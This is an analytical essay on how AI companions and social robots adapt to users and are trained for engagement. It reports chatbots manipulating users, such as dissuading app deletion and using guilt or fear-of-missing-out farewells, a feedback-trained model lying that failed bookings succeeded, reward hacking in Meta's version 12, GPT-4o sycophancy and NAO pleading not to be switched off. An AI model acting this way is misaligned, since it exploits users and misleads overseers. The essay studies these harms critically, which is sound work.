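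The experimenters at first counted the result as a success. They later realized that Sam had changed its story to get more work out of people, who gained little from the change. They asked other researchers whether this was good design or manipulation. Sanoubari calls the method ethically questionable because it can work without the person's knowledge. Berzuk and colleagues go further, writing that the robot "pressured" people. That word seems too strong for a change of script, but people can hardly correct for an influence they have not noticed.

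Other experiments suggest that group loyalty readily extends to machines. Seaborn describes mixed teams in which people favoured their own teammates, including robots, over the opposing team. She also cites a study in which consumers who felt that Amazon's Alexa speaker fitted their self-image were more inclined to buy things. A robot can change its accent to gain some of the trust that people normally develop in their own group through years of shared history and obligation.

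To match a group, the software also needs a description of that group, which is often crude. Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does cultural robotics need culture?*, criticise robot designers for reducing culture to nationality. Gender matching has a similar problem. Seaborn cites a review of work from 2005 to 2021 that found few of the expected effects of a robot's gender, apart from stereotyping. A designer who gives a care robot a woman's voice to make it more likeable may therefore encourage stereotyping without making people like the robot more.

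The best reply is that no robot is culturally neutral. Every voice has an accent, and a supposedly neutral one usually belongs to the designers' own group or to the majority. Fitting a robot to a user's language and manners can be ordinary courtesy. In another experiment that Seaborn describes, Arabic participants tended to accept a robot that spoke Arabic and followed Arabic conventions of politeness. A ban on matching would leave minority users with robots designed for other groups.

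This reply defends matching but not covert matching. Seaborn argues that software should not detect social identities when it has no need to, because identities are hard to define, they change over time, and whoever holds the information can misuse it. She suggests that a robot could ask people how they identify and let them decline to answer. She also doubts that a robot must seem human to be loved. Some owners of Aibo, Sony's plainly mechanical robot dog, have held Buddhist funeral rites for units beyond repair. Bell, then, probably does not need to claim a home town for people to grow fond of it.

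### Socioaffective alignment

Most of the arguments so far are about whether the companion serves the user's wishes, which they take as given. Kirk and colleagues object that a companion changes those wishes. In AI research, alignment means making a system reliably do what it ought to do. Developers usually specify the human goals that the system should pursue, called the reward function, and people then judge how well it meets them. Those judgments supply the reward signal. This method assumes that the goals are stable and that people formed them independently of the system.

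A long relationship undermines both parts, because the system can shape what its user wants and how the user judges it. In January, the software learned from Joseph's silences what he was like before he had met Bell. By December, Bell had partly shaped his satisfaction, so software that relied on it was to some extent measuring Bell's own influence.

Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for aligning an AI system with human goals while taking into account how the system and its user influence each other. They call the corresponding failure social reward hacking. It occurs, whether or not anyone intends it, when a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing.

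A standard for judging such a relationship must not shift along with the user's tastes. Kirk and colleagues take theirs from a psychological theory of basic needs, which gives three questions:

- Competence: does the user become more capable, or does the companion satisfy today's wishes while skills decline? A system might deliberately hold back some help for this reason.
- Autonomy: are the user's choices still his own after the companion has influenced his preferences?
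- Relatedness: does the companion help the user feel connected while leaving his ties with other people intact?

An outsider can use these questions to check more than satisfaction, such as whether Joseph still goes to his card game. But they don't settle every case. Kirk and colleagues set no thresholds and accept that a legitimate change of preference is hard to tell from undue influence. The needs can also conflict. A robot that nagged Joseph to play cards would serve his need for relatedness but override his decision to stay at home. Someone also has to judge what counts as growth or decline, which gives even a well-meaning charity a good deal of power over the people it wants to help.

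### Four tests for a change in a companion

The arguments on both sides suggest four tests. These apply to individual changes rather than whole products, since the same companion may make both harmless and harmful changes.

1. Whose purpose does the change serve? Sam's matched script got the robot more help and gave the helper little.
2. Would the user endorse the change on learning of it? The user has to learn what changed, why, and what the companion was like before. Since a companion can shape its user's judgement, the best time to ask is early.
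3. Can the user reverse it? This covers the effects on the user as well as the setting in the software.
4. Does it leave room for other people? A companion that fits perfectly can make everyone else seem like hard work.

Tutoring robots pass these tests most easily. When Kiwi raised the difficulty of a maths game, the change was meant to help the child learn, and a separate maths test could check whether it had worked. Few parents would object if told about it, and the software could lower the level again. A change to the tutor's identity needs more justification. Giving it the child's accent might hold the child's attention for a while, but it would pass the purpose test only if it also improved the child's maths.

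Even a tutor or therapy robot can replace contact with other people. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. He made more eye contact with it than with his teacher and showed fewer autistic behaviours than in class. The researchers who ran the session took this as support for using the robot, but also noted a risk of "permanent attachment" and a preference for robots over humans. Eye contact with a robot is worth having if it carries over to people, but it may not carry over if the robot keeps getting easier to deal with while the teacher stays the same. A therapist could make the robot gradually less accommodating, so that the child practises for the classroom.

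When a robot adapts to an older person, some changes are easier to justify than others. Joseph probably wouldn't mind if he learned why Bell had stopped making puns. The operator can't know whether the harbour childhood would amuse him or make him feel mocked, so it should ask him first. Leaving out the quarrel is worse. Joseph might welcome the omission as a kindness, but each retelling could change how he remembers Ruth, and his memory would not necessarily recover if Bell started including the quarrel again in December.

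Who makes a change to a companion matters a great deal. One of Ryan's users chose to name the robot after his late wife, and he knew what he was doing. If software had proposed the same name because it led to longer conversations, the change would have failed the purpose test and probably the endorsement test.

To leave room for other people, ElliQ's guidance limits how often the robot starts a conversation each day and has it suggest calls to family and friends. Berlinger and colleagues explain that the guidance also requires the user's agreement before ElliQ promotes a goal suggested by a caregiver. This protects the user from being steered toward a relative's goals as well.

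Endorsement is hardest to establish for a romantic chatbot. The adaptation can serve the user's own purposes, such as pleasure, comfort or practice at saying difficult things. But part of what people want from love is to be chosen by someone who could have chosen otherwise. A user who learns that his companion became devoted because software dropped whatever he disliked may find that he was never chosen. A user playing the imaginative game that Hornsby describes could learn this and carry on happily. The same adaptation can therefore be acceptable for one user and not for another, and the operator may not know which kind of user it has.

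The effects of shaping a companion to its user are also harder to reverse, because resetting a chatbot's personality doesn't immediately undo the user's attachment to it. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika chatbots have also directly tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

A partner leaves less room for others than a friend does, since most people have several friends but expect to have one partner. Nyholm cites an argument he made with a colleague that sex robots may block some people from relationships with other humans. A user with no such relationship in prospect has less to lose, though a chatbot that fits him perfectly may also remove his reason to look for one. It also matters a great deal what the chatbot learns to do. If jealous remarks about the user's friends held his attention and the chatbot therefore made more such remarks, the change would fail this test even if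 he enjoyed the jealousy. A chatbot that learned to ask how his evening with those friends had gone could pass.

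## How a companion is trained to keep people talking

A chatbot can learn to make jealous remarks, or pick up any other habit that holds users' attention, without a developer scripting it. The developer only needs a record of which replies users answered and a second model that learns to recognise such replies. Chai Research published the details of such a system in 2023. Its app lets people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The system's models are old now, but few operators have described their methods so fully.

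### How Chai scored a reply

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from the view that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining. They took GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in one conversation:

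*mean conversation length = total user messages ÷ number of conversations*

Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per conversation. On Chai's app, a few extremely long conversations made this average unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% ran past 5,000. The team therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages, which left out the longest ones, where dependence is most likely to be a concern.

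To raise the average, the team needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to judge replies is slow and expensive, so the team labeled them by what users did next. A reply counts as good if the user sends at least K more messages after it, and as bad otherwise. With K = 1, a reply is good if the user answers it. The team found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1 and that higher values did not help further.

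Chai used these labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores possible replies. It reads the recent conversation and one possible reply, and estimates the probability that the reply is good:

*R(reply) = P(good | reply, conversation so far)*

The chatbot then writes N different replies to each message, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Chai usually set N at 4. This method, known as best-of-N, selects among replies the chatbot could already have given and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. On average, the best of four random replies outscores 80% of the replies the chatbot could have given. The best of sixteen outscores 94%, but takes four times as much computation to produce.

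Chai used one reward model for all users, and Irvine and colleagues describe no stored record of individual users, so the system adapted to people in general but did not personalise. An operator could add a user model to the same system by giving the reward model each user's history.

### A worked example

Suppose Bell ran on this system with K = 2. One evening Joseph has a six-turn conversation about ferries, where each turn is one message from him and one reply from Bell.

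| Bell's reply | Messages Joseph sends after it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Good |
| 2 | 4 | Good |
| 3 | 3 | Good |
| 4 | 2 | Good |
| 5 | 1 | Bad |
| 6 | 0 | Bad |

The next night Joseph can't sleep, and he spends six turns telling Bell how much he misses Ruth. The rule gives Bell's replies the same labels as before. It counts messages, so one he sends in distress counts as much as one he sends because he is enjoying himself. If Bell's sixth reply persuaded him to stop and phone his daughter, the rule would label that reply bad.

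A week later, Joseph mentions another bad night, and Bell's software writes four possible replies. The scores here are invented.

| Possible reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Try to rest now. We can talk tomorrow." | 0.31 |
| "Would it help to ring your daughter?" | 0.46 |
| "I'm sorry. What kept you awake?" | 0.72 |
| "I was awake too, thinking about our harbour." | 0.78 |

Joseph hears the last one, in which Bell claims to lie awake at night. Nobody at the operator decided that Bell should say this. The question about what kept him awake came a close second, and a good listener might well have asked it, so the system does not always favour bad replies. But it favours a kind reply only when that reply also brings more messages. Although the labels don't record emotion, the reward model takes the text of the conversation as input, so it can learn which replies keep unhappy people in particular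 typing.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and many of them used all 70 in one conversation. The last replies before the limit would be labeled bad even if the user was eager to continue.

### What Chai's experiments found

Chai tested its reward models by randomly assigning live users to a chatbot with or without one. The largest gain in conversation length was 70%. Much of the improvement came from training data. With 24 million examples, conversations grew by about 50%, and each tenfold increase in examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. This favours operators that already have many users, because those users' conversations are the training data.

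The most informative experiment followed new users for 30 days and compared three versions of the label. Two versions used the app's button for rejecting a reply and asking for another.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
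| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain makes that about 130. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the first is probably lower than the other two, but those two may not really differ.

Training the reward model to predict longer conversations lengthened them the most but brought back the fewest users. This is probably because people sometimes keep typing when a reply is poor, for example to correct it, whereas asking for another reply is a clear complaint. The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that users do not come back for just anything that keeps them typing. However, none of Chai's measures showed whether the conversations did users any good.

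The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" printed where the gain from K = 2 should be. Chai evidently trusted the results anyway. According to *Strategic Round II*, Chai Research's timeline of its growth, the company deployed the best-of-four reward model in March 2023 and saw "a huge boost" in 30-day retention.

### Counting turns: XiaoIce

Microsoft had pursued a similar goal for years with XiaoIce, a chatbot launched in China in 2014 that had attracted 660 million users by 2018, by the company's count. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the chatbot's success as the expected number of conversation turns per session, averaged over one to six months because a short-term count is easy to inflate. A chatbot that keeps asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may get another message today, but over several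 months it drives people away. A skill that books a ticket quickly shortens today's session but may give the user a reason to return.

The engineers used the average number of turns per session more to guide their own work than to train the software directly. They added nearly one new skill a week, and the average rose from 5 turns in 2014 to 23 by 2016, where it stayed. Zhou and colleagues compare this average with 9 turns in conversations between people, a figure from their own user study. An earlier paper, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), treats the high average and the longest sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. The longest session ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, which could just as easily mean that the user was in trouble.

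Zhou and colleagues set a 30-minute timeout to make users take breaks, and XiaoIce could suggest going to bed if someone began a long conversation at 2 a.m. They worried that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality, which no human could match, might leave users addicted.

Microsoft's chatbot had a skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days" that started when it detected extremely negative sentiment, and this had happened in more than 50 million sessions. Zhou and colleagues list it among the "deep engagement" skills, which improve long-term engagement by meeting emotional needs. The skill may have comforted many people, but it also meant that a user's misery triggered a feature whose success Microsoft measured by continued use.

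### Watching faces: Lindsey

A robot can use its camera to judge engagement instead of counting messages. In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) tried this with Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England. Before the experiment, visitors completed only about 18% of its tours. About once a second, a model scored visitors' engagement from 0 to 1 using the robot's video. The software averaged the scores over each action, such as describing an exhibit, and set a reward based on whether the average was low, medium or high. Over eight weeks, Lindsey learned what order to visit the exhibits in and when to add a longer description.

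Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits than on the old fixed tour, and the rate of completed tours rose by about 30%. Both measures fell back when the researchers restored the fixed tour for two weeks. But the engagement detected by the camera, which the robot was supposed to maximise, fell during the learning period. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have interfered with the engagement model.

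Another possible explanation is that the total reward grew with the length of the tour, because every action earned something, even with bored visitors. On average, a low score was worth about 0.17 points, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 0.83. Six actions with moderately interested visitors therefore earned 3 points, while three actions with fascinated visitors earned 2.5. Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that their reward implicitly favours longer tours. Visitors on the fixed tour had also decided whether to hear more about an exhibit, and the learned tour took that choice away.

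This is unlikely to hurt anyone in a museum, where the tour ends after five or six stops. A conversation with a companion has no set end, so the same reward would favour continuing it indefinitely.

### Training on users' approval

An operator could reward what users say they like instead of how long they stay. To test the effects of this, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Unlike best-of-N, this training changes the model itself, so it can learn to give replies it would hardly ever have given before.

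In one setting, which resembled therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, but the user could not see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful behaviour and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

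Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who did and didn't. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The background details at first implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. An operator who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this, because the chatbot would behave well with 98 users in 100.

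The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the training material, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Screening out harmful conversations with another model before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather.

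The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would reward, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues respond that a small minority of real users who rate replies in this way would be enough. That is a good argument that such targeting could happen, but it gives little indication of how often it would happen in a product whose operator combines many signals.

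In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation of how an update made its chatbot more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the chatbot's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse.

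Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it. Users' approval had both helped to train the model and served as evidence that it was ready. OpenAI later said the decision was wrong and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

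OpenAI described this as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so it isn't certain that the ratings caused the sycophancy. Still, the episode shows that real users can approve of a change that the company withdraws as unsafe within days.

### Asking questions, out of care or for retention

Since operators seldom publish their reward signals, outsiders mostly have to study how companions behave. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they studied as a general-purpose chatbot. They sorted users' messages into five types, including distress and requests for help, and the replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement. They then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply to a vulnerable user.

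When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response, probably because the data combined many different characters.

The audit had data from repeated conversations only for GPT-4.1, which 110 people talked to weekly for four weeks. When someone described inner distress, it became about 8 percentage points less likely each week to ask a follow-up question. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, and it seldom challenged what they said. GPT-4.1 carried memories from one session to the next, which might explain the change, but the audit does not establish the cause.

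Chu and colleagues consider the decline in questions worrying, because questions help people work through their feelings instead of dwelling on them. But a follow-up question is one of the simplest ways to get another message, which is what Chai's rule rewarded. Replika might ask questions because its developers trained it to be supportive or because they trained it to keep people talking, and Chu and colleagues state that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. The comparison between products is also rough, because it uses only 47 Replika conversations, which users chose to donate, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study.

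### What operators say in 2026

Meta has been unusually direct about its objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and defines the goal as "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is the average share of days (or similar intervals) in the test period when a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at all.

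Meta's main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, which is nearly Chai's rule with K = 1 and a time limit. It used this prediction, along with predicted thumbs-up reactions, to choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions it released publicly after the July 2024 launch raised both measures in week-long trials, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

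Version 12 was the exception. The reward model that Meta had trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to get high scores from the reward model without engaging people more, and its use of emojis had jumped. Meta now treats it as a warning if the reward model favors a new version more than 65% of the time.

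This safeguard protects engagement from a faulty reward model. It would not catch a version that raised engagement by making people dependent, because that version would look like a success on both measures. Meta checks its models for safety before release, with automatic tests and with testers who try to provoke harmful replies. But none of the main qualities the team tracked in the replies, such as length, positive sentiment and preachiness, measured how users fared. The trials were also short, whereas XiaoIce's engineers averaged over at least a month because they knew that a week's figures could mislead them.

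OpenAI publicly takes the opposite position. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced plans to test advertisements, includes the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Keeping that promise would rule out the most direct form of what Chai did. But the promise doesn't mention how often people return or how they rate replies, and users' ratings were the new signal in the April 2025 update.

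## Where the operator's income and the user's welfare come apart

Advertising of the kind OpenAI planned to test rewards an operator for users' time more directly than any other source of income. A company funded by monthly fees has less reason to want long conversations. The gap between an operator's interests and the user's therefore depends on who pays the operator and for what.

### How operators earn money

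Companion apps make their money mostly from subscriptions, advertising and paid extras. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of these apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and all six except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium add-ons. Robot makers can also charge for the device or sell to institutions such as care homes.

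| Source of income | What brings in the money | What the operator has reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Each advert shown | More hours, whatever fills them |
| Subscription | Each renewal | A payer who does not cancel |
| Paid extras | Each purchase | Moments when the user badly wants something |
| Hardware | Each device sold | A good first impression |
| Sales to institutions | Each contract | Results that a manager can see |

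Operators can turn attachment directly into income by charging for extra features. Character.AI is free to download, but its $9.99 monthly plan gives the characters more memory, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company. The experiment with Hero, the storytelling robot, suggested that memory helps sustain a bond, so an operator that charges for memory is selling part of what makes a companion hard to give up. Its best customers are users who already mind when a companion forgets them.

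If a robot is sold outright, its maker may not care whether it sits in a cupboard once the return period ends, because the maker pays for the computing behind each conversation and earns nothing from it. A monthly fee, like the one for Joseph's robot, Bell, gives the maker a reason to care whether the robot is used, but it also creates the incentives of a subscription.

Stored conversations can also be put up for sale. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan in Character.AI's bankruptcy to auction the chats from more than 21 million US accounts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

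### A small model of the conflict

A made-up example shows how the form of payment matters. Suppose that a user who spends *t* hours a day with a companion gets a daily benefit of

*B(t) = 4t − t²*

In a hypothetical example, one hour a day with a companion gives the user a total benefit of 3, two hours give 4, three give 3 and four give none. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured such a curve for a real companion. The first hour provides good company. By the fourth, the companion is taking time from sleep, friends and exercise, and the losses cancel everything the user gained earlier in the day. Beyond four hours, the user would be better off without it.

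An operator that earns a fixed amount per hour wants *t* to be as large as possible. If the user quits only when the companion makes his day worse than having no companion, the operator can push him to just under four hours, where its income is highest and his benefit is almost zero.

Now suppose the operator charges a flat $40 a month, and the chance that the user renews is *B(t)/4*. He is certain to renew at two hours and certain to cancel at four. The expected income from each renewal decision is

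*40 × (4t − t²)/4 = 10(4t − t²)*

That comes to $40 at two hours and $30 at three. The operator prefers two hours, exactly as the user does. (Slightly less than two, in fact, because conversation costs money to run.)

Many operators combine the two sources of income. If advertising adds 50 cents an hour, or $15 a month for each daily hour, the operator's total becomes *10(4t − t²) + 15t*. This peaks at 2.75 hours a day, 45 minutes more than is best for the user, and reduces his benefit from 4 to 3.44, or by about a seventh. His benefit curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the first extra minutes barely reduce his benefit and he has little chance of noticing them.

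The comparison makes subscriptions look better than they are, because it assumes that people renew when the product does them good. They may renew out of habit, or because cancelling feels like abandoning someone. If renewal depends on attachment, and attachment grows with hours of use, the flat-fee operator wants long hours too. The person paying may also be badly placed to judge whether the product helps the user, as Joseph's daughter is. A subscription removes the direct reward for each extra hour, but it aligns the operator's interests with the user's only to the extent that the decision to renew reflects the user's welfare.

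### Whether competition protects users

The standard defence of the market is that dissatisfied users leave. If one operator's companion kept users engaged for nearly four hours a day but gave them almost no benefit, a rival could win them over with a companion that engaged them for only two. Regulators would therefore not need to know the right number of hours.

This is partly right. De Freitas and his co-authors note that companion apps lose many users in the long run, so people evidently can leave. Chai's retention results also give operators a reason not to pursue conversation length alone. Flourish shows that a company can also sell a companion on the basis of its users' wellbeing.

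But leaving has a cost, and the model shows how much a small cost matters. The benefit can also be written as *4 − (t − 2)²*. If switching to the ideal rival costs the user *s* units of daily benefit, he will put up with any number of hours as far as

*t = 2 + √s*

A switching cost of 0.25, a sixteenth of the best possible benefit, lets the operator keep him for an extra half hour every day, and a switching cost of 1 lets it keep him for a full extra hour. Companions probably have high switching costs, because he would have to tell a new one about Ruth and the ferries all over again. Personalisation raises the switching cost with each month of use, unless the user can take the user model with him. High turnover doesn't fully solve this problem either, because an operator that expects to lose most of its users within a few months has less to gain from treating them well.

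The defence also assumes that people who stay are getting what they want. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan dispute this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive desire for the next item and reflective preferences that weigh the session against the rest of the day. A platform that observes only behaviour cannot tell which of the two kept the user there. Users can therefore stay for a long time and benefit very little, even if the platform's owners want to make them happy.

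Whether more engagement is a good sign then depends on how the platform achieved it. Joseph may talk for longer because Bell's stories have improved, and be glad he did, or because Bell has got better at ending each remark with a hook, and regret it in the morning. The operator's chart looks the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a series of changes can raise engagement steadily until the user's reflective side decides to quit the platform altogether. Some dissatisfied users in this model therefore leave late, just after engagement has peaked.

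This theory was developed for social media, and it can't be used to estimate how many companion users are in this position. It does suggest an easy check. An operator could ask users the next day whether they were glad of the time they spent, and compare their answers with how many hours they spent.

Some users stay simply because they have nowhere better to go. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Many had faced high prices, long waits or gaps in insurance when they looked for therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. Several worried about dependence or privacy but kept using the chatbots. One said they wished they had a person to talk to instead.

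All 18 participants were already regular users, so the study cannot show how common this is, and none used a purpose-built companion. Still, it exposes a weakness in the argument from competition. Users compare a companion with their next best option, so someone with no therapist and few friends will accept a much worse deal than someone with a therapist and many friends. Lonely people are also a natural market for companions.

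### What companions do when users say goodbye

The best evidence on how products behave when a user's wishes conflict with the operator's income comes from moments when users are leaving. A dark pattern is a design feature that leads users to do something that benefits the operator and that they would not otherwise choose. One example is an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". De Freitas and colleagues looked for the conversational equivalent.

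They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In real conversations, users did so in 23.2% of 2,650 chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 chats with Flourish. The rate rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in the longest ones. Julian De Freitas explains in the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which tempts the operator of an app that makes money from engagement to act.

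The researchers then collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Each conversation started from scratch, so no companion had any history with its user.

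Two of the authors sorted the replies and found six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- dangling a reason to stay, such as a selfie (fear of missing out)
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion (emotional neglect)
- pressing the user with questions
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, or claiming that the user may not go

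At least one tactic appeared in 37.4% of replies across five of the six apps. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the overall figure to 31.2%.

Chai's low rate is surprising given its published training method, and it is a reason not to assume that engagement training produced these replies. The audit can't identify the cause, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character in a romantic drama may be possessive because its users like it that way. Operators may also have written such behaviour into their prompts, or the models may have learned it from fiction.

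The category of leaving too soon also covers many ordinary polite remarks, such as "You're leaving already?", which hosts say even when they want their guests to go. This was the most common tactic, at about a third of the replies counted as manipulative, so the share that most people would call manipulative is probably lower than 37%.

### What the farewells did to people

The researchers ran three experiments to test whether the tactics work. The abstract reports 3,300 US adults, though the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye message, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

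In the last experiment, a separate group of 1,137 people read a short exchange of the same kind and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from the two experiments.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
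| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing with questions | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The widely quoted "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent in the fear-of-missing-out group, an average of 3.60 against 0.23 after a neutral farewell. Time spent rose by 82 seconds, from 16 to 98, or about sixfold. These multiples are large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again.

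The message itself almost guaranteed some of that gain. In this condition, Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing before the user left but didn't say what it was, so anyone who wanted to know had to write back and ask. The participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been less set on leaving than someone who has to get up for work.

The small effect could still be worth a lot to an operator. If a million users a day each stayed 82 seconds longer, an app that sells advertising would gain almost 23,000 hours of attention daily. Nobody has tested whether the trick still works the tenth time, and users might well learn to ignore it.

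Curiosity explained why people stayed when the reply appealed to their fear of missing out, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect in any condition. For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. These explanations rely on ratings that participants gave afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned replies.

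The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie told one user that he or she was not going anywhere, the user offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". This politeness is striking because the users knew they were dealing with software, and an operator can exploit it even in users who feel no attachment.

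The fear-of-missing-out reply did not depend on attachment. In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well whether they said goodbye after five minutes of conversation or after fifteen. We can infer little from this about replies that appeal to guilt. A stranger who has chatted for fifteen minutes has little to feel guilty about, but someone who has confided in a companion for a year might respond very differently to hearing that it will be lonely.

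People's intentions to quit suggest that the market may not punish every form of manipulation. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressing people with questions all strongly increased their intention to quit. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, had no measurable effect on that intention, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The participants were imagining a fictional app, and intentions are a poor substitute for actual cancellations. But if the pattern holds, competition will eliminate the clumsy tactics while the most effective one stays in use.

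De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should reconsider these tactics, or at least "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". This is sound business advice, but it would leave users facing the tactics they are least likely to resist. In a summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), he adds that noticing the manipulative intent weakens the pull of curiosity, so telling people about the tactic may help.

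### Dark patterns in robots

A chatbot can only describe physical actions, but a robot in the living room can turn its head to follow a person who stands up, or lower its voice as he reaches the door. He also can't end the interaction by closing a window, as he could with a chatbot. Andriella and colleagues suggest that a robot's body may make personalised behaviour harder to ignore or walk away from, and that people may more readily see that behaviour as intentional or caring. They present this as a reason for concern about manipulation, not as an experimental finding about personalised robots.

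In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) studied something close to a goodbye with a robot. They let people choose whether to switch off NAO, a small humanoid robot, after a session with it. When NAO objected and begged to stay on, 13 of 43 people left it running. No operator profited from the plea, and people lost nothing by leaving NAO on, but the experiment shows that a plea from a physical machine can change what people do when they are about to leave.

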